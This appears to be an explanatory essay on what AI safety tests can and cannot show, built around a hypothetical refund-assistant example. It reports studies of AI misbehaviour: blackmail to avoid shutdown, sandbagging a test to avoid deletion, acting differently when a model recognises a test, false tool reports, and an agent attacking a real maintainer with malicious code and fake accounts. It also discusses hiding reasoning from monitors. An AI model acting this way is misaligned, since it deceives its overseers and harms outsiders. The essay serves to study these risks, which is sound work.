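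$$\sum_x R(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x \frac{R(x)}{T(x)}\,T(x)\,f(x) \le c \sum_x T(x)\,f(x)$$

With *c* = 3, the retailer's bound of 0.99% becomes about 3%. No value of *c* works for the customers who mix languages, because the test contains none of them. The retailer could instead assume that 90% of real conversations are like its scenarios and that the rest might all fail. That gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.99% + 10%, or about 10.9%, and more trials could not bring it below 10%.

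### How benchmark prompts compare with real ones

Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and another used a neural network's representation of its meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so a tester cannot approximate ordinary use by combining them.

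This gap is not very surprising, since the benchmarks' designers wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers and most users ask for other things. Kaur points out that the real queries represent only ordinary use. The benchmarks might still resemble the requests of people who deliberately misuse a model, but nobody seems to have published a large collection of those requests for comparison. The difference in text also doesn't show how much failure rates differ. That would require measuring failures both in a test and in real use.

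### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations with its previous model to predict how often a new model will misbehave in real use. The researchers pick user messages at random, delete everything after them, and have the new model write the next reply. One automated system searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model labels each reply for the kinds that OpenAI already tracks. The share of replies with a given label is the predicted rate for the new model in real use. After the release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way to check the prediction.

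For the retailer, this would mean taking last month's customer chats and having the new assistant answer the final message in each. If a tenth of the customers mixed languages, about a tenth of the test chats would too, even if no engineer had thought to include them.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, API users and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not apply to those uses.

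The team predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as hateful content and false claims about having used a tool. They registered the first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

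### How accurate the predictions were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual evaluation, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

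Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of only 13 changes across three releases, and just four of those changes concern GPT-5.4. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

Three of the six misses on the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. All four models scored 0.0% on those prompts, which suggested no change. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The suite was too small, or too unlike real use, to detect these changes.

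For the size of the rates, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Old model's rate | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
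|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false accounts of tool results would triple. But its prediction for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of only about a factor of 3.

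The simulation came closer than that simple assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall by the measure the team had registered in advance. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can tell before the release which ones they will be.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the customers were the same, a large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the worst errors. If it had reproduced the model's working conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly blame software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

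This suggests that the retailer's customers last month are a fair guide to next month's. However, Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show what happens when a model gains a major new ability. If the retailer let its assistant issue payments for the first time, customers might start asking for things that are not in the old chats. The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation. The earlier replies still come from the old model, and the customer might have responded differently to the new one. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions.

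### What a replay can miss

Replaying conversations does not remove the limit on rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, provided that their automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for that assumption is thin, because their only example is a fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the search would have found in data from before the release of GPT-5.1.

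Outside testers also lack OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI hopes that newer public collections will let outsiders audit models this way. A retailer that has never had an AI assistant could start with old customer emails, but people may write differently to a machine.

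### Whether a replay looks like a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so Williams and colleagues also checked whether replays look like tests. They showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. It mostly explained its answers by citing obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

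GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples in two groups of alignment tests. On this and the other measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

A replayed conversation is realistic mainly because a real customer wrote one side of it. A tester studying a situation that has never occurred has to invent it, and will probably leave clues that it is a test.

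### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but an agent also acts on files, databases and websites that may have changed since. Reconstructing all of them is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test should prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 as a programming agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of how tools had responded in other sessions, and read-only live services.

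A separate model was then shown the real and simulated versions side by side and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. That result is evidence that the tools were simulated realistically, but it does not show that the method can predict how a new model will behave.

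The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in conversations with simulated customers, as *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes. Tools that would change an account return made-up responses in the right format, and a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers, but could not show whether a real account would have ended up in the right state. Nubank therefore uses them to screen out bad candidates and bases the decision to deploy on results with real customers.

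### People who look for failures

Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations gives only an average failure rate, which will hold next month only if customers do not change their behaviour in response to the assistant. Suppose the assistant follows the refund rule except when it gets one unusual kind of request, to which it always responds with a forbidden promise. One customer in a million makes this request, and the retailer can expect one such promise a month. If that customer posts the conversation online and 2,000 people copy it, the assistant will make 2,000 forbidden promises in a month, even though it has not changed. At $400 each, they could cost up to $800,000.

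An average failure rate weights each conversation by how often it occurs, but a person looking for a failure picks the conversation most likely to produce one. Forecasts of the worst case among a million ordinary queries don't account for this either, because they are based on randomly sampled queries. This is why OpenAI still uses red-teaming alongside its simulations.

An adversary may also wait until a system has passed its tests before interfering with it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers this case. During testing, the system behaves exactly like a sound one, so no analysis of the results can distinguish the two.

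Suppose a test certifies sound systems with probability at least 1 − *γ*, and a certified system then handles *H* conversations that nobody checks. If the failure rate is *p* for a sound system and *v* under interference, the adversary can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

For 10,000 conversations, failure rates of 1% and 20%, and a 95% chance of certifying a sound system, the formula gives about 1,800 extra failures. The formula does not include the number of trials, so a longer or stricter test does not reduce this figure if it still certifies sound systems 95% of the time.

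The result holds only if the adversary keeps its access, knows or guesses when testing is over, and leaves no trace before then, and if nobody can withdraw the certificate afterwards. Singh also tested a case without the last condition, using a monitor that could permanently stop an agent. The monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, partly because the agent completed only about half of the tasks before the monitor stopped it.

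A test procedure can avoid false assurance by never certifying anything, but that makes it useless. Singh reports a simulation of one such procedure, involving 496,000 decisions about possible faults. The procedure never wrongly declared anything safe, which met the target of at most 5%, but it also issued no certificates, although the plan required it to certify at least 80% of sound systems. It needed at least 23 trials of a candidate to rule out a high failure rate, and it always moved on after 13 or fewer.

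The retailer would have the same problem if it required 299 clean trials but had money for only 150. It would never approve any assistant, good or bad. A report on a testing procedure should therefore state how often sound systems pass as well as how often unsound ones do.

### What tuning does to a suite's evidence

Developers use failed tests to improve the system. In ordinary software, this usually means fixing the faulty logic. When the programmer changed "or" to "and" in the refund function, the correction applied to every amount and order age that reaches that line, including those nobody had tested. Anyone can see why by reading the new line. A programmer could cheat by adding a special case for each failed test, but a colleague reviewing the code would notice.

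Training a model on failed cases changes millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which cases the fix covers. The model might learn the general rule, or only how to respond to cases like those in the training data.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how different these outcomes can be. They work at Anthropic, which had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three test situations, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

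| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better explanations of the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

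The last two copies did equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit covering situations unlike those in the training data. In that audit, training on material nearly identical to the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the copy trained to give advice had the best overall result.

The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on situations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies of test situations risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They also say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the test is "not a guarantee of safety", since their evaluations cover a limited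 set of situations.

Suppose the retailer's assistant had failed 12 of the 300 scenarios, or 4%, and the engineers trained it on those 12 until it passed them all. The new clean run is almost worthless as evidence, because the assistant would pass whether it had learned the refund rule or only the right replies to 12 stories. A fresh set of 300 scenarios would distinguish these cases. If the assistant still failed 4% of new scenarios, its chance of passing all 300 would be

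$$0.96^{300} \approx 0.000005$$

or about 1 in 200,000.

A suite can lose value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keep whichever scores best. That version may only have been lucky, as when a suite is rerun until it passes. If every version fails 1% of the time, independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes every scenario. The engineers need one set of scenarios for choosing between versions and another, rarely used, for the final claim. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such sets and control who can see them.

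### When the model has already seen the test

Tuning can also happen by accident. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a public suite's questions and answers, and articles about them. This is called contamination. A model that has memorized an answer can pass without the ability the question was meant to measure, and a model trained on articles about a safety test may have learned what the testers hope to see.

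A high score on an old public suite is therefore ambiguous, and running more trials doesn't help because a contaminated model will keep passing. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Evaluators can't do this when they test a new model on an old suite. The usual alternative is to write new questions and keep them private, but they stop being private if developers later train on the transcripts.

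### When a result expires

A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the retailer rents its model from another company, that company could replace it with a newer, cheaper or compressed version without telling anyone. The retailer's code and instructions would stay the same, but the 300 passes would have come from a model that its customers no longer use.

*CertClaim* (2026) presents a way to check from outside whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Telling similar models apart can take many requests. One of the paper's checks recognised a slightly compressed version of the model Devstral 8.3% of the time with 400 test requests and 91.7% of the time with 1,600. With enough requests, the method always caught a service that supplied Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the name of Claude Opus 5.5, and another that used a version of Qwen3.5 altered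 to stop refusing requests. However, when the researchers compared services with a fixed reference, they wrongly accused honest ones up to 87.9% of the time.

Another approach, described in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), uses cryptography. The developer first commits to one exact set of weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer has to prove that the results come from the committed weights. This prevents the developer from swapping in another model for the test or tuning the model to the chosen texts. The proof covers how the model processes those texts, so the retailer would still have to show that the texts resemble its customers' messages.

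Results can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because its users and instructions change. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. The retailer might see a similar shift in January, when customers return unwanted presents.

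## What does a pass show if the system can recognise a test?

The retailer can allow for a seasonal shift by testing again with January's conversations. New trials would help much less if the assistant followed the refund rule only when a conversation looked like a test. The worry rests on three premises:

1. The assistant breaks the rule less often in conversations it takes for tests than in conversations it takes for real.
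2. It takes the suite's scenarios for tests more often than it takes real conversations for tests.
3. Further trials of the same kind look as much like tests as the earlier ones did.

If all three are true, more trials give the retailer an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Suppose two assistants take every scenario for a test and every real conversation for real:

| Assistant | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in use | Chance that 300 trials all pass | Forbidden promises in a million real conversations |
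|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.1% | 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| Test-sensitive | 0.1% | 5% | 74% | 50,000 |

Three million trials would not distinguish them, because each would break the rule about 3,000 times. The retailer would know the 0.1% rate to within about 0.004 percentage points.

Real systems recognise tests imperfectly. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios that the assistant takes for tests, and *b* the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let *p*<sub>test</sub> be its failure rate when it takes a conversation for a test, and *p*<sub>real</sub> its failure rate otherwise. If the conversations are alike in other respects, then

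$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in the test} = (a-b)\,(p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{test}})$$

The gap disappears if the assistant can't tell tests from real use or behaves the same in both. Testing also provides some evidence if the assistant recognises only some of the scenarios as tests. If the test-sensitive assistant mistook a tenth of the scenarios for real conversations, its failure rate in the test would be 0.59%, and 300 trials would have an 83% chance of including at least one failure.

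### Volkswagen's emissions software

Ordinary software can recognise a test too. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

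More laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

Computer scientists later extracted the software from engine computers and found code that compared the distance a car had covered over time with the official test cycles. Anyone who reads code like this can see when the software changes its behaviour and what it does differently, without having to estimate either from samples.

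People wrote Volkswagen's code on purpose, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, for example because its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like exercises. There would be no line of code to find, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule this out. Testers have to look for it with experiments, which measure three different things: whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it raises the possibility unprompted, and whether its behaviour changes.

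### Identifying a test when asked

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models and GPT-5 as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a few, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms.

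To test whether the Claude models could recognise a simulation, the researchers showed each one pairs of transcripts, one from AISI employees' real work with the programming agent Claude Code and one from the simulation. When the simulation used the same ordinary tasks as the real work, the best model picked out the simulated transcript 62% of the time, and most models did worse than guessing. When the simulated tasks offered chances for sabotage, the models identified them much more reliably, often citing the high stakes.

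Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. Fake-looking tool responses cause the first kind, and a better simulation can reduce it. Asking a system to retrain its own replacement can cause the second kind, because the request may look like a test however realistic the details are. But if users make the same request in real life, it will raise the same suspicion. In the formula, *a* and *b* then rise together, so the test remains a fair guide.

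O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. O'Brien takes this as a sign that evaluation awareness is getting harder to detect. That may be right, but the figures would also fit a model that seldom considers whether it is being tested until somebody asks, because the question itself introduces the idea.

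### Unprompted suspicion

To measure how often models bring up a possible test unprompted, Souly and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for such mentions, and people checked the flagged passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

A model can mention that it may be in a test without believing that it is. The models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so its figure of zero is hard to compare with the others.

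The rate was far higher in a more recent pre-release test, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a high rate makes the test results harder to interpret, but it does not mean that 96% of them were misleading. If Mythos 5.2 considered the same possibility in 96% of its real work, the two rates would cancel out in the formula.

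These counts also depend on what a model writes down. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. A model that rarely mentions tests is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

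Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining the model's internal states. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read some of these states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a retailer that knew only the 43% figure could not tell whether the model would make more forbidden promises in use than in the test, or fewer.

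### Does behaviour change?

One way to find out is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what happens. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempted models to cheat, adding a line that called it "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The effect differed sharply between two versions of the same model:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
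|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, even the 34% may understate how often it would cheat when it suspected nothing. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task. Another warning sign is that Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of such traps, far less than other models, yet exploited the flaws that an ordinary programming task happened to have in its scoring.

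Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations. For systems like these, *p*<sub>test</sub> is higher than *p*<sub>real</sub>, so a suite's results overestimate the danger.

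Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it attributes to the test. Telling the agents what the evaluation measured made a large difference, while telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. The refund assistant could have the same problem. It might promise the customer $400 if it took a scenario for a test of helpfulness, but refuse if it took the same scenario for a test of obedience to the rules.

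This may also explain why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. But the two studies also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

### The July 2026 incident

Neither study involved harm to real people, but a test that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 nearly did. AISI gave the agents a hacking task on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the agents' internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

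In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas", so it may have attacked only because it had wrongly concluded that no real people were involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in October by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added information, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue, with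 simulated tool responses, or asked it about the situation.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits the model still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an exact 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

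A suite that only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have recorded mostly passes. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. A written question about the refund rule could mislead the retailer in the same way, so there is good reason to test what its assistant does in a whole conversation.

The incident counts against assuming that models always behave better in tests. It also makes it hard to dismiss bad behaviour in a test as unreal. These targets were real, and statements saying so did not stop the attack in the replay. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have one too. AISI's test had an unexpected route to the real world, and Anthropic found four other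 incidents in which a configuration mistake had connected its models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access.

The replay was itself a simulation, so it cannot show exactly what Mythos 5 would have done to a real person after reading the edited summary. To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. These are five of the results:

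| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked. The newer Claude models were much more aware of the test's purpose.

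GPT-6 Astra's result is unclear for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. A model may attack more readily than it would in real life if it treats its targets as fake, but less readily if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. A tester who records both cases as "evaluation awareness" will not know whether to correct the score up or down. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models say the same in real use.

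### Why capability tests give lower bounds

Developers also test whether a model is *able* to do something dangerous, and here a low score is the reassuring one. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw an ability out, for instance with better instructions, more tools, more time or extra training. If *s*(*m*) is the model's success rate with method *m*, then

$$\text{best } s(m) \text{ among methods tried} \;\le\; \text{best } s(m) \text{ among all possible methods}$$

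Random variation aside, the best measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best method for getting the model to perform. An agent might also start with only part of a dangerous skill and learn the rest from information it encounters during the task.

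The limits that testers set can also lower a score. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* notes that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. Barnett and Thiergart say that, to assess misuse by people, testers have to be better than attackers at eliciting the ability. Testers can have advantages, such as a copy of the model without safety training, as long as nobody steals or publishes the model's weights. A system that pursues its own aims is harder to assess, since it might use abilities that no human tester has discovered.

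### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which the model o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

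The experiment shows that a model can sandbag when the situation gives it a reason to, but not how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, found that models could underperform when prompted to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), there was no evidence at that time of models doing so spontaneously. These findings are a year old, and the models tested since are much better at recognising tests.

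Stronger elicitation can also help. Testers can train a copy of the model on examples of the task done well, which may bring out an ability it was withholding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, such as known security flaws. It can't be relied on for abilities beyond human ones, such as finding a kind of flaw nobody has thought of yet, because there are no examples to train on.

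Even so, "no upper bound" does not mean "no evidence". Suppose a tester gives a model a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability, and the elicitation would reveal that ability with probability *d* if it existed. If a thorough attempt finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

| Chance that elicitation would reveal the ability (*d*) | Probability of a hidden ability after finding nothing |
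|---|---|
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that good elicitation can make a hidden ability unlikely, even though it can't prove that the ability is absent. The disagreement is then about *d*, which testers can estimate with positive controls, here models trained to hide a known ability. But a model that had learned to sandbag by itself might hide its ability better than the controls do. If testers believed *d* was 90% when it was really 50%, they would put the remaining risk at 2.4% instead of 11.1%.

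## What other evidence can strengthen the claim?

Every result so far has come from running a system and scoring what it did. Dijkstra advised reasoning about the multiplier from its internal structure, which is also possible for some neural networks.

### Proving a property of a small network

A formal verification tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, and its output is their sum:

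$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x-y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, y-x), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the output must never exceed 1. A tool might first calculate that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose, because the two neurons are never above zero at the same time. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least *y*, the second neuron is 0 and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *y* is larger, the first neuron is 0 and the output is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1. This completes the proof because the two cases cover every possible input.

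Splitting into cases takes more computation as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron of this kind is either at zero or above it, so 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good tools rule out most of these without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

Levy and Perl describe an early success in which researchers proved safety properties of a 300-neuron network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such proofs at a few thousand neurons, though it depends on the network and the property. Research on verifying neural networks is active. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks,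 and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another round in Lisbon.

Besides the obstacle of size, the retailer would have to give the tool the property as a mathematical statement about the network's inputs and outputs. "The output is at most 1" already has this form, but for "the reply does not promise more than $100", someone would first have to define a promise in a way that handles every possible wording.

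### Certifying one input against small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to calculate this guarantee for images, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes.

Suppose a network decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. The tester makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The network classifies each copy, and the smoothed system gives the most common answer. If "pedestrian" is the most common answer by a wide margin, a small change to the original image cannot alter the result, because noisy copies of the changed image look much like noisy copies of the original.

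Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy is labelled "pedestrian", and let *r* be the size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. In the worst case, the change lowers the probability from *p* to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Pedestrian" keeps its majority while this is above one half, which is the case whenever

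$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The tester can't know *p* exactly but can put a lower bound on it by sampling, with the same exact method that the retailer used for its clean run. These are the results for *σ* = 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1:

| Noisy copies | Labelled "pedestrian" | Lower bound on *p* at 95% confidence | Largest certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 98.3% | 1.06 |
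| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.70% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.97% | 1.72 |

In an image with 10,000 pixels, a change of size 1.37 could alter every pixel by about 1.4% of full brightness. The certificate covers all such changes, including the one an adversary would choose, which no test suite can do. But it applies to a single image, and only to the smoothed system, which has to take a vote every time somebody uses it. It also guarantees that the output is stable, not that it is correct, so if the network confidently overlooks a pedestrian, the certificate guarantees that it will still do so after any of these changes.

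Text is harder, because there is no slightly noisy version of a word. *CluCERT* (2025) mentions an earlier method that hides random words instead. Suppose a customer's message has 20 words, and each copy shows the assistant only 5 of them. Replacing one word affects a quarter of the possible copies. If the assistant answers "refer to staff" for 90% of the copies, it must still do so for at least 65% after any one-word replacement, which is a majority. Replacing two words affects 45% of the copies, so only 45% are guaranteed to keep the answer, and the certificate covers only one-word replacements.

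That is a modest guarantee for an assistant that must decide with three-quarters of the message hidden. *CluCERT* describes the use of smoothing on text as limited and says existing methods require a lot of computation. It proposes a more efficient method.

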